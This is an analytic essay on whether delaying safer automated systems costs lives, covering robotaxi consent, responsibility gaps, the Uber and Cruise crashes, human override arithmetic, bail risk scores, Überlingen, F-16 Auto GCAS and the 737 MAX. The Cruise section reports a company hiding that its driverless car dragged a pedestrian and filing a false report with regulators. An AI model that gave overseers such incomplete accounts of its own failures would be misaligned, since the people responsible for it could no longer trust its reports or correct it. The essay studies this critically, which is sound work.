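A careful driver who switches to a car that is 10 per cent safer than average more than doubles the danger she poses. She still benefits whenever a reckless driver switches, so whether her own risk rises depends on who else switches. With a car that is 80 per cent safer, the problem disappears. Sparrow and Howard expect cars to go fairly quickly from being safer than the average driver to being safer than the best one, and Waymo's injury record somewhat supports this.

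If the condition holds, people killed by robotaxis have no valid complaint that the government traded their lives for others'. They may still have a claim against a company whose car was at fault.

### People who never agreed to a trial

The argument that admitting the system lowers everyone's risk works only if the system is already safer when the government admits it. In 2016 Kalra raised the possibility of allowing driverless cars that were not yet quite as safe as people, because experience on the road might improve them sooner and save more lives overall. Suppose the example's system kills 120 people instead of 100 in each of its first two years, then becomes 80 per cent safer than human drivers a year earlier than it would have with small test fleets. The early start causes 40 extra deaths and prevents 80, but everybody on the road in the first two years faces a higher risk. Someone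 who lives in the city for all three years faces less risk overall, while someone who moves away after two has borne extra risk for other people's benefit.

Ellen Steinke, a Chicago writer who used to work in clinical research, objects to trials on public streets in an October 2026 opinion piece for Streetsblog Chicago. Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, can't choose whether to encounter a Waymo, and she asks whether they are becoming involuntary test subjects. Jonathan Slotkin's comparison with a clinical trial has the same problem, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part, including those on the placebo. Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to the risk of being hit by either a robotaxi or a human driver.

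No pedestrian agreed to share the road with a newly licensed 17-year-old, so ordinary traffic has a consent problem too. Müller and Gogoll hold that the risks of traffic are not negligible and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. For most people, the compensation for the risks of human driving is that they get to drive too. Someone who never rides in a robotaxi gets no comparable benefit from a company's trial unless it makes her street safer, and the trial is meant to find out whether it does.

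Steinke accepts that asking everybody on a street for consent is impractical, and she concludes that this makes independent oversight and public input more important. There is a precedent in medicine, where American rules allow some emergency trials on patients who are too ill to consent, provided that the researchers consult the community first. Steinke wants Illinois to require an independent evaluation in winter conditions before it authorises driverless pilots. She also criticises a state bill that would bar Chicago from regulating the vehicles itself.

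If a community can agree on behalf of its members, it can also refuse. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) treats the questions that self-driving cars raise as collective decisions, which individual morality can't settle alone. In a poll by The Argument, 28 per cent of Americans said their city or town should allow self-driving cars and 41 per cent said it should ban them. A council that follows such opinion may be making a serious mistake, but it has the authority to make it. Anyone who calls the councillors killers would have to say the same of the voters who wanted the ban.

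### What an official has to answer for

The responsibility premise is right if "count against" means that officials have to justify the deaths their delay leads to. How much they have to justify depends on the other premises and on whether the cars were ready. Even saving the full 80 lives a year in the invented example is only a strong reason to allow the system. Anyone who accuses the officials of killing would also need to show why choosing the worse policy amounts to causing the crashes.

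An official who delays a safer system can deserve serious blame without being a killer, depending on what she knew and why she delayed. Miller's supervisor already believed that the new insulin was safe and effective, and by Miller's account he held it back to avoid looking hasty. Diabetics could still get animal insulin, so the delay may have caused few deaths, but nobody learned anything from it. California's DMV was responding to a known fault, and it has said what evidence would lead it to review its freeway order. If Waymo produces that evidence and the officials leave it unread for a year, their conduct will be much closer to the supervisor's.

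## Accountability when an automated system fails

If officials have to justify keeping a safer system off the road, the company that runs it should have to answer for the people the system kills. In the invented example, the system saves 80 lives a year but kills 20 people. A common objection to the cost-of-delay argument is that the system should not be deployed until someone is accountable for those 20 deaths.

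Some people who make this objection think accountability matters in itself. When a machine kills someone, the family should learn who was responsible and why it happened, and saving lives elsewhere doesn't make up for not telling them. This concerns the balance premise, because it adds a harm to weigh against the lives saved. Others want accountability because it keeps the safety figures accurate. Companies write their own crash reports, and if they lose nothing by leaving things out, a regulator can't know whether the system kills 20 people or 60. This concerns the safety premise, and it is the better reason for delay.

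### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does, in which case a family can't find out who was. He started from the usual rule that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. That rule gives clear answers for ordinary products. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

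When a machine keeps learning, it can be hard to hold either its operator or its manufacturer responsible for a failure. Matthias imagined a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower, and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave a bad command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The system also learns by trial and error, so it can't learn without making some mistakes. Matthias argued that even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, we still don't know who is responsible for this failure.

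In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers can reply that they warned the buyers it might attack the wrong targets, and that a machine able to choose will do things they couldn't foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish the aircraft. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, partly because the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible. Matthias, by contrast, thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that law and morality would have to adapt.

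The argument is weaker for robotaxis. Sparrow's rule is about war, where somebody means to kill, and even there he accepted that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible. Robotaxi companies also have more control than Matthias's lift maker. As Steinke notes, self-driving cars don't necessarily retrain themselves on every trip. Waymo collects data from the road, changes the software and decides when to release it. Its engineers may not have foreseen that the release of August 2025 would send cars past stopped school buses, but they knew updates can break things, and they chose how much to test. We can blame them if they tested carelessly. If they tested carefully and still missed the fault, there may be nobody to blame, just as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van.

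### Liability without blame

Under strict liability, courts can make a company pay for the harm its product does without finding that anybody was careless. Matthias himself mentioned insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Strict liability is often better for victims than the rules for human drivers, because they don't have to prove who made the mistake, and a taxi company is easier to find and has more money than most motorists.

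Compensation doesn't explain a death, though, and the families Sparrow describes want to know why it happened as well as who was responsible. A public investigation can tell them why without putting anybody on trial. If a government took three months to set up a liability rule and an investigating body, the delay would lead to 20 more deaths in the invented example. Somebody could reasonably accept that delay, though it would be better to write the rules while the company is still testing. Keeping the system out for good because some of its victims will have nobody to blame would mean accepting 100 deaths a year instead of 20. Some of those 100 victims might have nobody to blame either, since some drivers flee and others did nothing wrong.

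### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The only employee in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, so it was about 110 metres away when it detected her. It could have braked to a stop on the dry road in about 30 metres.

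Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency, and relied on the operator to do so. The operator, Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there contributed too. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber.

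Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had once partnered with Uber, so it passed the decision about the company to another county (ABC15, *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*). In March 2019 that county found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (letter quoted in WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self driving*, 2019). Uber had settled quickly with Herzberg's family (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, while the prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job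 only" (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber had chosen to leave the emergency braking to her, so this wasn't a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Several people had some control, but prosecutors charged only the one in the driver's seat. The board's investigation explained more about Herzberg's death than the prosecution did, including why the car hadn't braked and what part Uber played.

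### Whether a person in place is enough

A company that keeps a person supervising an automated system will usually have somebody to blame, even if that person had little real control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible such people feel. They asked 274 volunteers to supervise a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. The volunteer then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options.

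The screen always showed six actions. Some volunteers could select any of them, while for others a simulated AI greyed out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. A safe action was always available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash. The volunteers then rated how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the drone's crash.

Only the volunteers with a single available action felt less responsible, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group was also the only one that chose more accurately and more quickly than the others. Limiting volunteers to one action therefore made the drone safer but also made its overseers feel less responsible. Volunteers in all groups could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

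Someone who can only approve or reject one proposal is in much the same position as people in the single-action group. She may be named in an accident report without feeling that the decision was hers. Leaving her two options seems to fix this with little downside, and Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer choices that aren't real.

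Their own experiment shows why that is a danger. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet the volunteers with several options took more responsibility than those with one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have avoided, since they had made more mistakes than the single-action group. The task was a simulation, the volunteers weren't trained overseers, and a questionnaire measures how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are. But a company that wanted overseers to accept the blame could probably achieve that by adding a second button, even a useless one.

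Vasquez had less help than these volunteers, who heard an alarm before they had to act. Uber's car detected Herzberg but didn't alert Vasquez, its safety driver. Putting a safety driver back into a robotaxi makes someone accountable only if the driver gets a warning, enough time to respond and working controls.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived, and Zipper reports that she received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

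The next day, Cruise described the crash to three regulators without mentioning the dragging. Its staff showed California's DMV a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the rest from another agency and received the full video ten days later, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023). An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services, recalled in a declaration filed with the CPUC (2023) that a Cruise manager had phoned and said the car stopped immediately.

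Cruise was somewhat more open with NHTSA, the federal regulator. Its staff tried to play the whole video in a call, but the part that showed the dragging didn't run, and they sent the agency a full copy the same day. But Cruise's written report left out the dragging, although NHTSA required an account of what happened after the crash. Another report, ten days after the accident, didn't correct the omission. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise later wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, which the CPUC called misleading.

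The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with no set end date. The company paid the CPUC $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty, at $7,500 a day. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated with investigators and set up a safety compliance programme. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed the robotaxi business that December.

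If accountability means that a victim can find somebody to answer for her injuries, there was more of it for the robotaxi than for the human driver who hit her first. Cruise was easy to identify and paid a large settlement, whereas the DMV still listed the first car as unknown three weeks later. The failure was that regulators had incomplete information. The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension: the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety promptly.

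That second ground should persuade even someone who cares only about the number of deaths, because the cost-of-delay argument depends on a reliable estimate of the system's safety. Nobody knows whether suspending Cruise led to more deaths or fewer, because its cars had driven far too few miles to estimate how often they would kill someone.

Waymo would be as dangerous as human drivers only if it had hidden more than four injury crashes for every one it reported, and insurers, police and injured people would surely have noticed. Cruise's failure to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian, by contrast, didn't change its crash count, because regulators already knew about the collision. But the omission hid a fault in how the software responded after a crash, which other Cruise cars probably shared.

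A regulator that suspends companies for faults also gives them a reason to hide faults. Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had shown the DMV everything on the first day. Companies will be candid only if they expect worse consequences for hiding a fault than for the fault itself, and a penalty of $7,500 a day is trivial for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permit for lying is a more serious threat, provided that companies that report faults honestly can expect to return once they fix them.

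A delay for lack of data applies to one company at a time. Tesla and Zoox had released too little data for outsiders to judge their robotaxis, so a city could make them wait and let Waymo operate. Each company could end its wait by publishing its mileage and opening its crash records to an independent auditor.

### Rules for cars without drivers

Britain has gone furthest in deciding in advance who is responsible when a self-driving car fails. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises it to drive itself. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the car is driving itself, but remains responsible for things like insurance. If nobody is in the seat, a licensed operator takes on duties of its own. These protections wouldn't have helped Vasquez, since she was supervising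 a test car that still needed a human to watch it.

The Act also deals with the problem that Cruise exposed by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a self-driving car first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

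Ministers must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A car only 10 per cent safer than the average driver would probably not meet that standard, because a few reckless drivers lower the average. In late 2026 the full system was not yet running, and the government was aiming to have it running in the second half of 2027.

American states are still working out how to ticket driverless cars. California Insider reported that police in California can now cite the cars, with the notice going to the company. Colorado has no such rule yet. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* reports that Waymo has more than 100 driverless taxis in Denver. In September 2026, one drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market while vendors were setting up, and days later another tried to drive through roadworks. State representative Chad Clifford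 wants a clear way to ticket the company, and his colleague Jenny Willford is preparing a bill to let the state enforce safety rules on such cars.

Clifford argues that it's unfair for a company to have more rights on the road than an individual driver. Tickets are also useful as records of a car's mistakes written by someone other than the company. Waymo defended its school-bus remedy by saying it had received no citations since March, but that is evidence only in places where police or school districts can issue them.

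## Human override and what it costs

A company may put a person in charge of an automated system so that somebody will take the blame, but a better reason is that she may catch its mistakes. The effect of her veto, unlike that of a ban, depends on which outputs she rejects. She can reduce the number of mistakes even if she is worse than the system at the work as a whole.

### When overrides help

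Suppose that a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and gets 50 of them wrong. A doctor judging the same scans alone would get 100 wrong. All these figures are invented. The doctor now sees the system's answers and reverses 40 of them. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. If 25 of the 40 were system errors, she removes 25 errors and adds 15, so the total falls from 50 to 40. If only 15 were system errors, she removes 15 and adds 25, and the total rises to 60. In general:

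total errors = system's errors + overrides − 2 × errors caught

Overrides therefore help when more than half of them catch errors. The doctor's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, because the mistakes she would have made on the other 960 scans never happen.

| Who decides | Overrides | Errors caught | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| System, with a doctor who overrides well | 40 | 25 | 40 |
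| System, with a doctor who overrides badly | 40 | 15 | 60 |
| System, with a doctor who overrides at random | 40 | 2 | 86 |
| Doctor alone | – | – | 100 |

In this example, a doctor who overrides the system badly causes 10 extra errors, while withholding the system causes 50. Even if all 40 of her overrides were mistakes, the total would be 90 errors, compared with 100 without the system. Letting a person override the system can't add more errors than the number of overrides.

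It is hard for the doctor to be right in half her overrides, because the system is wrong on only 5 per cent of scans. She has to pick out scans on which it is wrong ten times as often as usual. The task gets harder as the system improves. If it made only 5 errors in 1,000 scans, a doctor who overrode it 40 times would correct at most 5 errors and add at least 35. She could still reduce the total number of errors, but only by overriding it fewer than ten times.

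The rule of one-half assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If they don't, an override is worth making when

chance that the system is wrong > A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the harm of rejecting a sound output and B is the harm avoided by rejecting a faulty one. Suppose that missing a tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. When the system finds no tumour, the doctor should order the biopsy if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong. Most of her overrides may then turn out to be mistakes, and she will still be doing her patients good.

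### One override and the power to override

In the version where the doctor overrides well, 15 patients get a wrong answer because she intervened, and each of them can truthfully say that the system had it right. But if the hospital took away her veto because of those cases, it would have 50 errors instead of 40. Successful overrides can mislead in the same way. The doctor who overrides badly also saves 15 patients from a wrong answer, and any one of them could give moving testimony for keeping a veto that does more harm than good.

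Whether an override was mistaken is therefore a separate question from whether the person should have the power to override. One case can be enough to establish that an override was a mistake, but deciding whether someone should have the power requires a record of many cases. The power can also be limited. A hospital can let only some doctors override the system, or allow overrides only for certain kinds of scan.

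Records of overrides are easy to misread. The cases that people override are unusual, so the system's average accuracy is a poor guide to them. In the example, the system is right on 95 per cent of scans but on only 15 of the 40 that the good doctor reverses. This may be partly because she has information the system lacks, such as that the patient moved during the scan. And when a person rejects an option, usually nobody sees how it would have turned out.

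### Judges and risk scores

Bail decisions have all these problems, and researchers have gone furthest towards solving them there. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score and a recommendation based on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in one large mid-Atlantic city. The law there let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, so everyone agreed on what counted as an error.

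The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They jailed 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention. The defendants they released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than those they released in line with it. This gap is weak evidence against the judges' decisions, because the first group had higher scores to begin with, and the data contain no outcomes for the defendants they jailed, who had no chance to miss court or be arrested again.

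Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look careless just for releasing more people. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how the 85 per cent with the lowest scores would have behaved. This required estimating outcomes for defendants who had been detained. Defendants came before whichever judge was on shift, so every judge saw much the same mix of people. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given score, and their results show how risky that whole group was. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everybody.

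An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Some 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. On average, the judges also seem to have jailed the safer defendants. About 15.9 per cent of the released defendants missed court or had a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83 per cent, the people they jailed would have had a rate of roughly 9 per cent.

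The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and had similar experience and politics, but were less likely to be former police officers. The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the score leaves out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

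The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify the good ones and let only them override, although a judge's earlier cases do help to predict her later ones. Training judges may be more practical, as may limiting overrides for the reasons that the worse judges relied on.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study's findings apply best to quick vetoes by people with little extra information. People have done better in other settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines a child-abuse hotline where a software glitch had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it took a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had information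 about the family that could make a wrong score look odd.

Incentives also affect how often people override a system's recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, officials may accept outputs they think are wrong to protect themselves, and a low override rate doesn't prove that they agree with the system.

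### Trusting too much and too little

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a system automation bias, which leads people to override too seldom, and the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it algorithm aversion, which leads them to override too often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the American cruiser Vincennes as an example of aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?* By their account, its crew rejected the ship's correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

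Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may have caused this, but people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways too, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. An online task also lacks the pressure of a real decision.

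They also cite research in which people made more errors of over-reliance when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This further weakens the human veto as a safeguard. As a system improves and its errors become rarer, a person has to override the system more selectively to do any good, but has less reason to stay alert.

### Überlingen

Some overrides leave much clearer evidence than a bail decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev taking 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were heading for the same point near Lake Constance, at the same height. Both had a collision alarm called TCAS, which detects other aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

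| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Alarm warns of traffic | Alarm warns of traffic |
| 43 | Air traffic controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | Alarm: climb. The pilot starts to descend | Alarm: descend. The crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | Alarm: descend faster |
| 8 | Alarm: climb faster. The plane is still descending | |

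The Tupolev's copilot noticed the conflict at once and pointed out that the alarm called for a climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Both planes descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

Investigators seldom know what would have happened without an override, but in this case they could calculate it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran simulations and found that the planes would have passed each other safely if both crews had accurately followed their alarms' first instructions. The alarms had worked as designed.

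In the scan example, one wrong override harms one patient. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew's override also made it dangerous for the Boeing crew to obey, because each instruction was safe only if the other crew followed theirs. When a system coordinates several people, letting each decide separately whether to obey can be worse than having no system for that encounter.

The Tupolev's crew had a reason to follow the controller instead of the alarm. The rules on the alarm were incomplete and partly contradictory, which BFU lists among the underlying causes. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the alarm's own guide for pilots described it as a "back-up" to air traffic control. The controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that managers at the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years. Maintenance that night had also removed the visual warning from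 his screen and cut his direct telephone lines. He didn't know what instructions the alarm was giving either crew, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. BFU lists his late instruction and the crew's decision to follow it as immediate causes. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets rules for flying, gave the alarm precedence over controllers.

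Along with the override, a delay in installing a software update contributed to the 71 deaths. Before the accident, engineers had developed a change that lets the alarm reverse its instructions if one plane goes the wrong way. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the updated alarm did reverse them, and the planes would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

### A system that overrides the pilot

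Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of deaths among F-16 fighter pilots. Pilots black out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Air Force Magazine, the US Air Force fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, and the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems went off so early and so often that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

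The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital terrain map, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts may date from different times, and both come from organisations that built the system.

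The designers avoided frequent false alarms by making the system wait. In test flights, pilots didn't want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds to hitting the ground. Auto GCAS acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time are left, by which point an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. The override rule applies here with the machine overriding the person, and because the machine waits so long, nearly every intervention catches an error. That also makes the count of saved pilots fairly credible, though some of them might have recovered at the last moment without the system. The first pilot saved did help, by pulling up harder than the system was.

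Test pilots had insisted on being able to overrule the system at any time. NLR reports that they changed their minds after finding that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum safe height. The version the Air Force adopted still lets a pilot end the recovery or switch the system off. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a pilot can override the system if the map is wrong, and an unconscious pilot won't use the override.

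The Air Force was slow to reach that point. Its laboratory began research in 1984, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, and interest revived in 2005. By 2010 engineers had shown that the system could work on the F-16, in flights with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, but the Air Force began installing it only in September 2014. DefenceTalk counts 24 deaths in 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, or about 1.8 deaths a year. At that rate, roughly seven pilots would have died in the four years between the demonstration and the first installation.

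Seven is probably an overestimate of the losses caused by the delay. Engineers still had to fit the system to working squadrons, and it didn't run on older F-16s, whose analogue flight computers had no software to update. But some of the delay looks avoidable. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* reports that the Pentagon was slow to adopt the technology until the prospect of saving money on aircraft changed the argument. The military planned to add it to the newer F-35 in about 2024, then brought the date forward to 2019.

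Matthew LaCourse and William Dubois were among the F-16 pilots who died while Auto GCAS was being introduced. LaCourse crashed in November 2014 and Dubois in December, both after becoming disoriented. A pilot whom the system saved a few weeks later wrote to the laboratory that he had known them both and that their crashes "may have been preventable" with earlier installation. Most deaths caused by a delay can only be estimated statistically, but an F-16 crash leaves enough flight data to test whether the system would have pulled that aircraft up.

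### When the person was right

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-known argument against always letting the machine overrule the pilot, a rule that would be sensible if Überlingen and the F-16 were the only cases. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

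On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and the flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta by hand, but their written report didn't mention cutting the power. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They repeatedly pulled the nose back up but never cut power to the motor, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

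The crew who landed in Jakarta were right to override MCAS, whatever its average record, because once the sensor had failed, the software was wrong every time it acted. The Ethiopian crew's experience shows that a switch alone doesn't make an override possible, since a pilot also has to know when to use it and be able to fly the aircraft afterwards.

The Lion Air and Tupolev crews had different evidence about whether to trust their instructions. On the 737 MAX, the captain's instruments disagreed with the copilot's, a sign that the aircraft was getting false information. Nothing in the Tupolev's cockpit suggested that its alarm was faulty, and the captain went against it because a person with authority had given him a different order. A specific reason to think a system has bad data is a much better reason to override it than a general preference for human instructions.

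In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. He judged it a false alarm and chose not to alert his superiors to an attack (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). The system had detected only five missiles, and Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more. The satellite data included no information about how the Americans would start a war.

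He later said that he had been far from certain, but under the rule for unequal harms he didn't need to be. Suppose that reporting a false alarm would have been nine times as bad as dismissing a true one. Then he was right to dismiss the alarm if he thought it had more than a 10 per cent chance of being false. The ratio is a guess, but ground radar would have shown real missiles within minutes, while a false report might have set off a war that nobody could stop.

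Petrov made a good decision on what he knew, but nobody can say how many people would have died if he had reported an attack. For a launch to follow, his superiors would have had to believe the report, and Soviet leaders would have had to order the launch before the radar contradicted it. They might have doubted the report for the same reasons he did. The claim that he saved the world needs the same scrutiny as a claim that an override killed somebody. His case is also famous because he was right, so we can learn little from it about how often officers in his position would be right.

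### Showing that an override killed somebody

Überlingen is a rare case in which critics can prove that an override killed people. Investigators simulated the encounter with both crews obeying the alarm, so they know what would have happened without the override. Only 36 seconds passed between the alarm's instruction to climb and the collision, so little else could have changed the outcome. The system had also been tested enough for investigators to rely on its instructions in that situation.

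Accusing someone of causing harm by overriding an automated system is a guess unless we know what would have happened without the override. Bail judges who override risk scores probably cause some crimes that the scores would have prevented. Researchers can estimate how many but can't identify which ones, just as we can't tell from a crash rate whom a robotaxi would have saved. The estimate is enough evidence to change the rules on overrides, but not to accuse a particular judge over a particular defendant. There is even less evidence when a commander rejects an AI system's war plan, because nobody can observe how the enemy would have responded to it.

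An override is harder to blame for a harm when many events come between them, even if following the system would clearly have prevented it. Suppose a judge releases a man whose risk score favoured detention, and he kills somebody a month later. Detention would have prevented the killing, so the override was one of its causes. But the man chose to kill, and police, lawyers and others may have had chances to stop him. The judge might also be among the 10 per cent whose overrides prevent more crime than they allow.

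Blaming a death on an override assumes that the system would have prevented it, so it matters how well the system was tested. Before October 2018, anyone who saw a 737 MAX pilot disable MCAS could have accused him of switching off a safety feature that Boeing's engineers had approved, but its behaviour with a failed sensor had not been adequately tested. Auto GCAS, by contrast, had made more than 2,000 recoveries in flight before the Air Force installed it. If a pilot switched it off without a reason and flew into a hillside, investigators would have good grounds for saying that the decision killed him.

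Proving that an override caused deaths doesn't settle how much blame the person who made it deserves. The Tupolev's captain had seconds to choose between two instructions, under rules that didn't make clear which took priority. A crew that followed a controller against the alarm today would be breaking an explicit rule, so they would deserve much more blame even if the simulation gave the same result.

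## The argument applied to autonomous weapons

Some writers on war make a similar argument about weapons, that requiring a human decision leads to deaths a machine would have prevented. They have far less evidence than Waymo does, and nobody can rerun a battle the way the Überlingen investigators could simulate the last minute of the flight with both crews obeying their alarms. These writers want to protect two groups, an army's own soldiers and the civilians near its enemy, and a weapon that protects one group can endanger the other.

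### The argument in its advocates' words

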